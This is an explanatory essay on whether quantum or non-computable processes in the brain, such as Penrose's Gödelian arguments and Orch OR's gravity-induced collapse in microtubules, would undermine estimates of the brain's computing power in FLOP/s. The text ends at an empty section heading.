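# Quantum and non-computable theories of the brain, and what they would do to estimates of its computing power

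## What a brain compute estimate assumes

Estimates of how powerful a computer must be to do what a brain does usually assume that quantum and non-computable theories of the brain are false. Some proponents of these theories hold that neurons exploit quantum effects like those used in quantum computers. Others hold that thought depends on processes that no computer program could reproduce. Only a minority of physicists, physicians and philosophers defend either view.

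A brain compute estimate is an estimate of how many operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks. The usual unit is FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. A floating point operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer holds in a form similar to scientific notation.

### Building an estimate

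The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that compares several ways of making the estimate. One is to take a function of the nervous system that engineers already know how to imitate, such as part of the retina's work, and scale up the computing power it needs to the whole brain. Another is to calculate how many operations are physically possible with the brain's energy supply. Carlsmith puts most weight on a more direct method, which is to count the signals that pass between cells and estimate how much computation each requires.

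The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long fibre to junctions called synapses. There it usually triggers the release of chemicals, which push the voltage of the next neuron up or down. If that voltage crosses a threshold, the next neuron fires in turn. A companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives the ingredients of the calculation:

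10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 operations per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The low end is the product of the three low values, and the high end is the product of the three high ones. Each factor is open to argument. The spike rate is lower than in many older estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes per second. Neurons can fire that fast, but they cannot keep it up. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The simplest model needs one operation per spike, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The estimate allows up to 100 operations to cover complications, such as the way the effect of a spike rises and fades over some milliseconds.

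Carlsmith separately allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires, which again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s across 10^11 neurons. Learning is harder to estimate, though various models of it plausibly fall within the same range. Other signalling in the brain, through diffusing chemicals, electric fields and non-neuronal cells, seems unlikely to add much because it tends to be slower, less precise or less common.

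Carlsmith considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 at under 10%. For comparison, a V100 graphics processor, which cost around $10,000 in 2020, could do up to about 10^14 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith compares estimating brain compute to looking at an old bridge to find out whether you have enough bricks for a new one. If the old bridge took 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 will do, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. Likewise, a brain compute estimate can be right about how much computing power is enough even if less would do. If quantum or non-computable theories of the brain are right, the estimated amount may not be enough, because the count has missed some of the work the brain does.

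Two features of the method limit which theories can change the estimate. First, the estimate covers only how inputs relate to outputs, so a process that produced conscious experience without affecting behaviour would not alter the figure. Second, a process inside a cell counts only if it changes the signals that cell sends to others, so a model can leave out or summarise much of a neuron's chemistry.

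Carlsmith's estimate assumes that sufficiently powerful non-quantum computers can in principle perform the brain's tasks, a premise he states but does not defend. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom list a similar assumption, which they call "computability", in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a Future of Humanity Institute roadmap for copying a brain in software. They assume that either a Turing machine could compute the brain's activity, or whatever it could not compute has no relevant effect on behaviour.

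### What "computable" means

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936 to define what it means to calculate by following rules. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite list of instructions. Each instruction specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states. In the first state, the machine writes 0, moves right and switches to the second. In the second, it writes 1, moves right and switches back. If it starts on a blank tape, it prints 0101... forever.

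More elaborate lists of instructions can add, sort, or play chess. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine, the ancestor of the general-purpose computer, can imitate any other Turing machine by reading that machine's instructions off the tape. A problem is computable if some Turing machine solves it in a finite number of steps. The definition puts no limit on time or tape, so some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Computability is therefore a very weak requirement, and a faster processor will not help with a problem that fails it.

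Such problems exist, and the best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Many cases are easy. A program that counts up from 1 and stops at the first number divisible by both 7 and 11 will stop at 77. Other cases are much harder. Suppose a program searches through all positive whole numbers a, b and c, and all whole-number exponents n above 2, and stops when it finds a^n + b^n = c^n. It will never stop, but nobody could learn that by watching it run. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no such numbers exist, and mathematicians did not prove it until the 1990s.

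No single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Suppose one could, and call it H. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and halting if the answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, its behavior contradicts H's answer. H is therefore wrong about D, so H cannot exist. The proof does not rule out people or programs settling any number of individual cases.

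Brains are physical objects and need not follow instructions on a tape. The link between brains and Turing machines is the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process to any required accuracy. The name is a little misleading, because Turing and the logician Alonzo Church were concerned with what a human clerk can work out by rote with pencil and paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) stresses that their arguments do not support claims about simulating physical systems. Physicists, including David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram in 1985, proposed the physical versions much later. Whether a computer can simulate a brain therefore depends on the laws of physics.

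Logic alone does not rule out a machine that can determine whether any given program halts. If no such machine can be built, the reason is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine that takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. It would complete infinitely many steps within two moments, so it could run any program, even one that never halts, and report whether it halted.

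The phrase "to any required accuracy" also matters, because a Turing machine handles discrete symbols and can't be expected to match exactly the voltages and concentrations that, at least in classical physics, vary continuously. *Simulation Quantization* (2014) therefore gives a version in which computation need only approximate a physical process as closely as the case requires. A brain may require only modest accuracy. Sandberg and Bostrom point out in their Future of Humanity Institute roadmap that brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so a simulation would soon differ from the original in detail. It could still behave as that brain might have behaved under slightly different noise, which is enough for a compute estimate.

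### Superposition, decoherence and microtubules

A superposition is a quantum state that combines several alternatives, such as two positions of one particle, which can interfere with each other. Each route to an outcome has a number called an amplitude. If a particle can reach the same spot by two routes with amplitudes a and b, the probability of finding it there is |a + b|². This generally differs from |a|² + |b|², the probability expected if the particle took just one route or the other. The difference, called interference, can raise the probability or reduce it, even to zero. Quantum computers work by arranging for the amplitudes of wrong answers to cancel.

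Interference is easily lost. A water molecule that bounces off the particle leaves in a slightly different direction depending on where the particle was, so it carries away information about the particle's position. Once enough of this information has leaked into the surroundings, the observable probabilities return to |a|² + |b|². This loss of interference is called decoherence, and the decoherence time is how long a superposition lasts before it happens. Engineers carefully isolate their qubits, the two-state quantum systems that serve as units of information in a quantum computer, and cool many kinds to near absolute zero. A neuron is warm and full of water, so much of the dispute is about decoherence times.

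Microtubules are the structures most often proposed as the site of quantum effects in neurons. They are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide, built from a two-part protein called tubulin. Their well-understood functions involve no quantum computing. They stiffen the cell and help give it its shape. Motor proteins carry cargo along them, in a neuron for up to a metre from the cell body to the end of the fibre. When a cell divides, microtubules pull the two sets of chromosomes apart. Plants, fungi and liver cells also have microtubules, so their presence in neurons is not by itself evidence that they play a role in thought.

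The best-known theory of this kind is "orchestrated objective reduction", or Orch OR, which Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff have developed since the 1990s. Penrose, a British mathematical physicist, argues that human understanding is not computable and that an unknown physics of gravity and quantum collapse explains why. Hameroff, an American anaesthesiologist, proposed that this physics acts in microtubules.

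### Three different claims

Discussions of these theories often run together three claims that would do quite different things to a compute estimate.

The mildest possibility is that the brain performs many more ordinary operations than a count of synapses suggests. Perhaps a neuron's branches do elaborate calculations, or its proteins process information. Some published figures that allow for such processes are well above Carlsmith's main range. Carlsmith's survey includes one of 10^19 calculations per second that allows for interactions within a neuron's branches, and two of 10^21, one based on proteins and the other on microtubules. The roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute goes as high as 10^43 FLOP/s, for a simulation that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. All of these are finite amounts of conventional computing. If one of them turned out to be necessary, the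 estimate would rise, but the reasoning behind it would still hold.

A bolder claim is that the brain is a quantum computer. All chemistry involves quantum mechanics, but this claim also requires superpositions that last long enough to take part in processing information and then affect which neurons fire. A quantum computer that obeys standard quantum mechanics cannot solve the halting problem or any other problem that a Turing machine cannot solve. Its possible advantage is speed. A full description of n qubits generally takes 2^n amplitudes, and *Semantics and simulation of communication in quantum programming* states that simulation on a Turing machine takes at least exponential resources in the most general case. The estimate of the brain's computing power in FLOP/s would stay finite but might be far beyond the capacity of any classical machine, while a quantum computer of modest size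 could perhaps do the same job. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* distinguishes the thesis about what physical systems can compute from a stronger version about how efficiently they can compute it, and a quantum brain could violate the stronger version without violating the original.

Penrose claims that something in the brain is non-computable. If so, no amount of computing power would be enough to reproduce it. A machine with 10^50 FLOP/s would fail as surely as one with 10^15, and an ordinary quantum computer would fail too. Only this claim makes the brain's computation unbounded in the strict sense. An enormous table of answers could in principle reproduce any finite stretch of behaviour, but somebody would have to know the answers to write the table, and Penrose claims that no general procedure could generate them.

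A theory can claim that the brain uses quantum effects without claiming that it does anything non-computable. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap suggests that a quantum simulation of every particle in the brain would plausibly suffice even if "quantum mind" theories were correct. That is reasonable for a theory that keeps to standard quantum mechanics, whose equations a computer can solve given enough time. It does not hold for Penrose's theory, because he thinks those equations leave out the process that matters. Orch OR combines extra processing in microtubules, quantum superposition and a non-computable collapse, but evidence for one part need not support the next. Even if an experiment showed that microtubules process signals, or that they sustain superpositions for a useful length of time, a Turing machine might still be able to reproduce everything they do.

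## The argument from Gödel's theorem that human understanding is not computable

Penrose argues from mathematical logic that something in the brain is non-computable. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of rules that a computer can follow yields every truth of arithmetic. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas, and later Penrose, concluded that for any given computer program, human mathematicians can see truths that the program cannot prove. Most of the logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument reject it, though they disagree about which step is wrong.

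### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough for a computer to check any derivation. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. A statement is provable in a system if some derivation ends with it. A system is consistent if no statement and its negation are both provable in it. A computer can list everything provable in a system by working through the possible derivations one after another. Conversely, logicians can turn any program that prints mathematical statements into a formal system, so Gödel's results apply to programs too.

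Gödel gave every statement and every derivation a code number, so that statements about numbers could also be statements about what is provable. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, he could construct a statement G(F) that amounts to "G(F) is not provable in F". Suppose that G(F) were provable in F. A computer could check the derivation, and F contains enough arithmetic to reproduce the check, so "G(F) is provable in F" would also be provable in F. This is the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, G(F) is not provable in F, which is what G(F) means, so G(F) is true.

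Gödel's second theorem concerns the statement that F is consistent. If F is consistent, this statement is not provable in F either.

Penrose prefers a version about programs, which uses the same trick as the proof about the halting problem. Let A be a program that halts only when it has established that another program will run for ever, and suppose it is never wrong. Let E be a program that takes the text of any program and uses A to check whether that program runs for ever when given its own text. If A halted when checking E, E would halt too, and A would be wrong. So E runs for ever on its own text. Anyone who knows that A is never wrong can work this out, but A can never establish it.

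Penrose uses the name "P-sentences" for statements that a particular computation never halts. Fermat's Last Theorem is one, and G(F) is another.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued in roughly these steps:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts and works by definite rules, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
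2. If F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G(F).
3. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
4. The human can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the human mind.
5. The same goes for any other machine, so no machine is an adequate model.

Lucas compares this to a game. The mechanist, who believes that the mind is a machine, first specifies a machine, and Lucas then finds a truth that it cannot produce. The mechanist may add that truth to the machine as a new axiom, but the improved machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. Programming the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever does not help, because that is also a definite rule, and the system that includes the rule has a Gödel sentence too. Turing had remarked that a human can outdo only one machine at a time. Lucas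 replies that this is enough, since the mechanist must eventually settle on one machine.

The trouble is in step 3. Gödel's proof establishes a conditional: if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that this conditional is provable in F, so the machine can follow Gödel's reasoning as well as the human can. To conclude that G(F) is true, the human also has to know that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to Ernest Nagel and James Newman's earlier version of the argument.

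Humans cannot always tell whether a system is consistent. In *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 reply to Penrose, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he would bet his left leg that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Standard set theory also seems consistent to him, but he has no idea whether it remains so with an added axiom about a certain enormous kind of infinity. He reaches these opinions by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a program from using the same method.

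The philosopher Peter Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, added as an axiom. If the hypothesis is false, a finite calculation can show it, and Peano arithmetic can reproduce any finite calculation. The combined system is therefore consistent if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true, which nobody knew in 2018. The ability to tell whether any given formal system is consistent would amount to the ability to solve the halting problem. Lucas cannot assume that humans have this ability, because he would be assuming his conclusion.

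Lucas answers that we must assume our own thinking is consistent or give up on thinking altogether, and that a mind may argue informally for its own consistency even though a machine cannot formally prove its own. But even if I know that my mathematical reasoning is consistent, I don't know that F is consistent unless I know that F describes my reasoning. Paul Benacerraf raised the possibility in 1967 that the mind is a Turing machine but cannot find out which one. This is easy to overlook in Lucas's game, because the machines that come to mind have a few short axioms that a mathematician can inspect. The relevant machine is the one that matches a human mathematician, and its specification might be as complicated as a brain.

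### What Gödel himself concluded

In his Gibbs lecture of 1951, Gödel made a weaker claim than Lucas later would. He concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems of a fairly simple type that no humanly conceivable proof could settle, or both. These problems are about whether certain equations have whole-number solutions.

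Suppose the statements an idealised human could prove are exactly those provable in some system F. All of them are true, so F is consistent. G(F) is then true but not provable in F, so the human cannot prove it. The human cannot prove its negation either, because the negation is false.

Gödel believed the first alternative but did not think he could prove it. He observed that if the mind were a machine, it could not fully understand its own functioning, and might mistake this inability for inexhaustible powers. Gödel took the brain to be, by all appearances, a finite machine, so he concluded that a mind that surpassed every machine could not be reduced to the brain. Penrose instead attributes the mind to the brain and concludes that the brain's physics is non-computable.

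Koellner's paper tests these claims in a formal theory called EAT, which has axioms for arithmetic, for truth, and for what an idealised human mind can prove. The axioms are deliberately generous to Lucas and Penrose. The idealised mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Everything it can prove is true, and it knows this of each statement. Gödel's either-or conclusion is provable in EAT. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson worked out what happens to three versions of the claim that the mind is a machine:

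| Claim about the idealised mind | Result in EAT |
|---|---|
| Its mathematical output is the same as some Turing machine's | Consistent |
| It knows that its output is the same as some Turing machine's | Consistent |
| There is a particular Turing machine whose output it knows to be the same as its own | Contradictory |

An idealised mind could therefore be a machine and know that it is a machine, as long as it does not know which machine it is. Lucas's argument supports rejecting only the third claim, but he needs to reject the first. Since the first is consistent with EAT, nobody can refute it from these assumptions.

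### Penrose's first argument

Penrose set out his first version in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Its official conclusion is carefully worded: mathematicians do not establish truths by using a "knowably sound" algorithm, where a sound algorithm is one that produces only truths. Few of his critics dispute that. The dispute is over whether an algorithm that nobody can know to be sound is a realistic alternative, and Penrose argues that it is not:

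1. Suppose that mathematicians establish truths by following some algorithm, equivalent to a formal system F.
2. Mathematicians do not submit to obscure rules that they cannot understand. They accept a proof only if they can break it down into steps that are obviously valid.
3. They could therefore see that the axioms of F are true and its rules valid, and so that F is sound.
4. They could then see that G(F) is true, although it is not provable in F.
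5. So F does not capture what mathematicians can do after all.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2. The steps that a mathematician writes down may all be simple even if the brain that finds and checks them runs on a program too complicated for anyone to understand as a whole. Chalmers points out that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which processes a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the program, and nobody could see by inspection that they are valid.

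In *Between The Motion And The Act*, the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin (1995) makes the example more concrete by imagining a program that contains a description of every particle in Penrose's brain and the physical laws for calculating what the particles do next, but no mathematical axioms. If someone attaches a simulated voice and ear, it will give the same opinions about mathematics that Penrose would. Penrose could not read the program in a lifetime, let alone determine whether it is sound. He could perhaps infer that it is sound from the fact that it accurately simulates his brain, together with confidence in his own reasoning. But that inference would be empirical, like trusting a calculator because of who made it, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from reasoning in that way about itself.

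In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) accepts that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible. He finds it far-fetched because it would have to correctly answer questions beyond standard set theory, and answering such questions never helped our ancestors survive. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which humans later applied to mathematics. By 2016, according to Aaronson, he was suggesting that this evolutionary argument could replace the one from Gödel's theorem. The evolutionary argument is a reasonable objection to the idea that evolution built a specialised theorem-proving module. But a general capacity to learn and reason could also be computable, so Penrose needs the premise that understanding is non-algorithmic, which is what he set out to show.

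He also argues that an unfathomable algorithm must have come from somewhere. If engineers produced a robot mathematician using procedures such as neural networks and simulated evolution, they would know those procedures even if they could not follow the result. Penrose proposes to apply Gödel's theorem to the procedures. However, engineers could know how a system was trained without knowing that it will assert only truths. Penrose sees this gap, and he argues in several sections of *Shadows of the Mind* that the robots could find a computable way to weed out their errors.

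The logician Solomon Feferman found several technical slips in the book, including a confusion between consistency and a stronger property. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), he judges that correcting them would not change Penrose's case. Like Penrose, Feferman thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he says Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction.

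### "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which most of its reviewers missed. It does not require anyone to examine F and judge whether it is sound. In Penrose's restatement of 1996, a mathematician reasons like this:

1. Suppose that F captures all the methods of proof available to me, or "I am F" for short.
2. I trust my methods of proof, so on this supposition F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". Adding a true statement to a sound system gives another sound system, so F′ is sound too.
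3. It follows that G(F′) is true and is not provable in F′.
4. But I have just derived G(F′) from my own methods of proof and the supposition that I am F, and those are exactly the resources of F′.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other system.

Chalmers thought this much better than the first argument, and admitted that no knockdown refutation immediately presented itself. On reflection he blamed step 2, in which the mathematician is certain of being sound. He shows that this certainty leads to a contradiction even for a being that is not a computer. Consider a sentence S that amounts to "I do not believe S". If I believed S, I would also believe that I believe it, and I would then hold contradictory beliefs. I am certain that my beliefs are not contradictory, so I conclude that I do not believe S. But that is just what S asserts, so now I believe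 S after all, and my beliefs are contradictory. Nothing in this reasoning assumed that I follow an algorithm. (EAT avoids the problem by limiting how statements about provability can refer to themselves.)

Penrose answers that the trouble comes from letting the mathematician pronounce on every kind of sentence, whereas he had restricted his argument to P-sentences. He imagines a being that can always tell whether a P-sentence is true, which no computer can do, and that can safely be certain all its pronouncements are correct. The sentence "I do not believe S" causes this being no difficulty, because for such a being it is not a P-sentence, so the being need not pronounce on it. For a computer it is a P-sentence, because whether a computer will ever assert something is a question about whether a computation halts, so the difficulty remains. Penrose concludes that the assumption of computability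 caused the trouble.

This shows that a non-computable being could be certain of its own soundness, but not that humans are such beings. A mechanist can accept that a computable being could not have this certainty, and give up the claim that humans have it. Penrose regards that as an attack on mathematics itself, but it concedes less than he suggests. A mathematician can accept every proof she has checked without having a mathematical guarantee that her methods will never lead to a false conclusion.

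Later work has tried to settle the matter formally. Penrose's reasoning applies truth and provability to statements that themselves mention truth and provability, and careless rules for such statements produce paradoxes. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) reconstructs the argument in a theory called DTK, which allows these statements without paradox. In DTK the argument is invalid, and neither of Gödel's two alternatives is provable or refutable. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends the two steps that Koellner rejects, by interpreting the relevant formulas as statements of arithmetic, but does not find the argument fully conclusive. A follow-up, *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), leaves open whether the mind surpasses F or F surpasses the mind. In the second case, no human could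 determine whether F is consistent.

### Why mistakes matter

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, because every statement, including G(F), is provable in an inconsistent one. Putnam therefore suggested to Lucas in conversation that humans might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are slips, which they withdraw when someone points them out, whereas a truly inconsistent system would assert anything.

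That is a fair description of people, but it also fits a computer program that makes mistakes and corrects them. Lucas claims that such a program would still be subject to Gödel's results, which is not true in the sense he needs. Consider a program that classifies other programs as "halts" or "runs for ever". It starts with the answer "runs for ever" for every program. It then runs them all, a few steps of each at a time, and changes its answer to "halts" whenever one stops. It changes each answer at most once, and its final answers are always right. No formal system has exactly those final answers as its theorems, because the halting problem would then be solvable. However, the program never indicates which of its "runs for ever" answers are final.

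Penrose is not much concerned with individual slips. He says his argument is about what mathematicians can perceive in principle, and that their errors can be corrected by an ideal standard. He asks how mathematicians could have access to this non-computable ideal if they were mere computers. The program just described shows one way a computer can approach a non-computable ideal, though without proofs or insight.

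History also gives some reason to doubt that humans can simply see whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, built a formal theory of sets that turned out to be inconsistent. Penrose counts this as a correctable error, and mathematicians did correct it. Still, Frege was mistaken about the kind of question that the argument requires humans to get right.

### A finite number of answers

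Only an infinite collection of questions can be non-computable, because a program can contain any finite list of answers. Even somebody who typed ten characters a second without sleeping for 80 years would produce only about 25 gigabytes of text, which would fit on a memory stick.

Maudlin uses this point against the step from Gödel's theorem to physics. Penrose could not understand a question that took 100,000 years to pronounce, so an interrogator could have only finitely many different conversations with him. A computer could in principle store his side of all of them. It could therefore produce anything Penrose could say or write, so his behaviour cannot prove that the physics of his brain is non-computable.

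Penrose finds this unreasonable. By the same logic, he says, astronomers could never learn anything from the motions of the planets, since a big enough table could reproduce any finite set of observations. He adds that, even setting aside who could fill it in, the table would be exponentially larger than the person it imitates. He is right about the size, which makes the table implausible as an account of how mathematicians think. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10^1477 possible questions of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

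But in this reply Penrose makes a different claim, that no program of reasonable size could do what mathematicians do. Gödel's theorem does not establish that. The only way to find out how large a program must be to do good mathematics is to try to build one.

### What AI systems have proved

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it was widely regarded as the most important open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that they had verified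 it with several proof-checking programs. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, the kind of statement Penrose's argument concerns, and is Koellner's example of a truth that no human could simply see. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search for the proof from a simpler mathematical setting. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so Claude did much more than check the proof. Claude is a program running on ordinary digital hardware, so everything it does is computable.

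Computable systems now contribute to mathematics at the highest level, which Penrose did not expect. In 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage the fluent, intelligent-sounding conversation of the robot mathematician in *Shadows of the Mind*. He also saw no good reason to expect bottom-up methods such as neural networks to be a good way to find an algorithm for mathematical understanding. Even Feferman, who rejected the Gödel argument, agreed that machines could not share the understanding at work in actual mathematical thought. These views were easier to hold when computers were poor at finding proofs. Now that computers do such work well, the claim that it requires something non-computable has lost its practical support.

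Someone who sides with Penrose could point out that a human steered the search, and could also point to the form of the proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called unreadable. Penrose thinks mathematicians work with ideas and that the symbols on the page matter much less, so he could say that Claude handled the symbols without grasping the ideas. That may bear on whether Claude understands mathematics, but a brain compute estimate concerns only what a system can do.

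The idealised version of Penrose's claim is about every P-sentence that a perfect mathematician could prove given unlimited time, and no finite number of successes by a machine could show that it would match such a mathematician. A proof in Lean is a derivation in one fixed formal system, and if that system is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. However, the record of human mathematics does not show that people go beyond such a system. Feferman notes that most everyday mathematics can be carried out in relatively weak formal systems, and that the mathematics used in science appears to need nothing stronger than Peano arithmetic. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from doing all of that mathematics.

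Penrose says that he also has reasons independent of Gödel's theorem for expecting a new kind of physics in the brain. They come mainly from the unsolved problem of how and why superpositions in quantum mechanics give way to definite outcomes.

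## Gravity-induced collapse as the source of non-computability

The established laws of physics appear to be computable. Penrose believes that human understanding is not, which would mean that the brain depends on a law physicists have not yet found. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) write in *Consciousness in the universe* that the only serious place to look for this law was the measurement problem, a gap in quantum theory. Penrose proposes that gravity makes superpositions collapse, and that non-computability enters when they do.

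### The measurement problem

Quantum mechanics has two rules for how a state changes. Most of the time the state follows Schrödinger's equation, which is smooth and deterministic, and a superposition remains a superposition. When someone makes a measurement, physicists apply the second rule, under which the state jumps at random to one of the alternatives, with a probability that depends on that alternative's amplitude. This jump is called collapse, or reduction.

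Quantum mechanics does not define what counts as a measurement. A measuring instrument is made of atoms, and if they also obey Schrödinger's equation, the instrument should enter a superposition of different readings instead of showing one. Schrödinger illustrated the problem with a cat whose life depends on whether a radioactive atom decays. His equation puts the cat in a superposition of alive and dead, which he thought absurd.

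Some physicists think the quantum state only summarises what an observer knows. Followers of Hugh Everett hold that collapse never happens and that every outcome occurs in its own branch of the universe. Decoherence explains why the alternatives stop interfering but not, by itself, why only one remains. Penrose takes collapse to be a physical event that happens whether or not anyone observes it, and calls it objective reduction, or OR. Other physicists have proposed collapse theories that involve neither gravity nor the mind.

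Collapse is a natural place for Penrose to look for non-computability, because standard quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for its outcome. But he needs more than randomness. A computer with a random number generator cannot predict the outcome of a particular collapse, but it can produce outcomes with the same statistics, and that is enough for an estimate of the brain's computing power. Penrose needs the outcomes to follow a pattern that matters for thought and that no program can generate.

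### How long a superposition would last

The physicist Lajos Diósi proposed the central rule in the 1980s, and Penrose later reached it by a different route, from Einstein's theory of gravity. In that theory mass curves space-time, so a body in a superposition of two places should put space-time into a superposition of two shapes. There is no exact way to match the points of one shape with the points of the other, which makes it unclear what it means for the whole superposition to change with time. Penrose treats this as an uncertainty in the superposition's energy. Unstable atomic nuclei also have a slightly uncertain energy, and the larger the uncertainty, the sooner they tend to decay. Penrose expects the same of superpositions:

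τ ≈ ħ / E_G

Here τ is the average time before collapse, ħ is the reduced Planck constant (about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds), and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For a body that might be in either of two places, Penrose (2026), in *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality*, finds E_G by starting with two identical copies of the body that coincide exactly in one place. E_G is the energy it would take to pull one copy to the other place if gravity were the only force between them.

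The general formula, in the form used by Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, is

E_G = (G/2) ∫∫ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′

where G is the gravitational constant and δρ(r) is the difference in density between the two arrangements at point r. Diósi's and Penrose's conventions differ by a factor of 8π, so published figures need converting before anyone compares them.

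E_G is tiny for light objects. Hameroff and Penrose say that an isolated electron might stay in a superposition for thousands of years or more. A 10-micrometre cube of crystal in a superposition of two positions, about the width of an atomic nucleus apart, should stay that way for some seconds, or perhaps minutes. A superposition of a 10-kilogram cat alive and dead would collapse in far less than 10^-43 seconds, too quickly for anyone to observe.

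The crystal's lifetime depends on how its mass is distributed as well as on its average density. Nearly all of an atom's mass is in its nucleus, and moving many compact lumps by their own width takes much more gravitational energy than moving a smooth block the same distance.

### How many tubulins a conscious moment needs

In Orch OR the superposed objects are tubulins, and the two alternatives for each one differ by a shift of its atomic nuclei of about a nuclear width. A rough calculation can treat tubulin as if it were all carbon. A carbon nucleus has a mass m of 2.0 × 10^-26 kilograms, and the theory's usual figure for its radius a is 2.5 × 10^-15 metres. Separating two copies of it costs about

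Gm²/a ≈ 1.1 × 10^-47 joules

Under the collapse rule, one such carbon nucleus would remain in superposition for about 300,000 years. A tubulin weighs as much as some 9,200 carbon atoms. The nuclei shift by much less than the distance between them, so their energies add up. The total is roughly 10^-43 joules per tubulin, which gives a superposition of 10^9 tubulins a lifetime of about one second.

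Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, give 500 milliseconds for 10^9 tubulins, which is close to this rough result. Because E_G grows in proportion to the number of tubulins, larger superpositions collapse sooner:

number of tubulins ≈ 10^9 × (500 milliseconds / τ)

Proponents of Orch OR have often assumed that a conscious moment lasts 25 milliseconds, to match brain rhythms of about 40 cycles per second. This requires 2 × 10^10 tubulins, 20 times as many as a moment of 500 milliseconds. McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, reports that Hameroff and Penrose spread these over about 20,000 neurons. With 10^9 tubulins in each neuron, about one in a thousand of them would take part.

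Hameroff and Penrose later suggested that the slow rhythm might be a "beat" between much faster vibrations, like the throbbing of two musical notes that are slightly out of tune. Collapse could then happen after only 10^-8 seconds, which would make it easier for the superposition to survive that long. But the formula above would require 5 × 10^16 tubulins. At a million tubulins per neuron, that would involve about half the neurons in the brain.

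### The missing non-computable law

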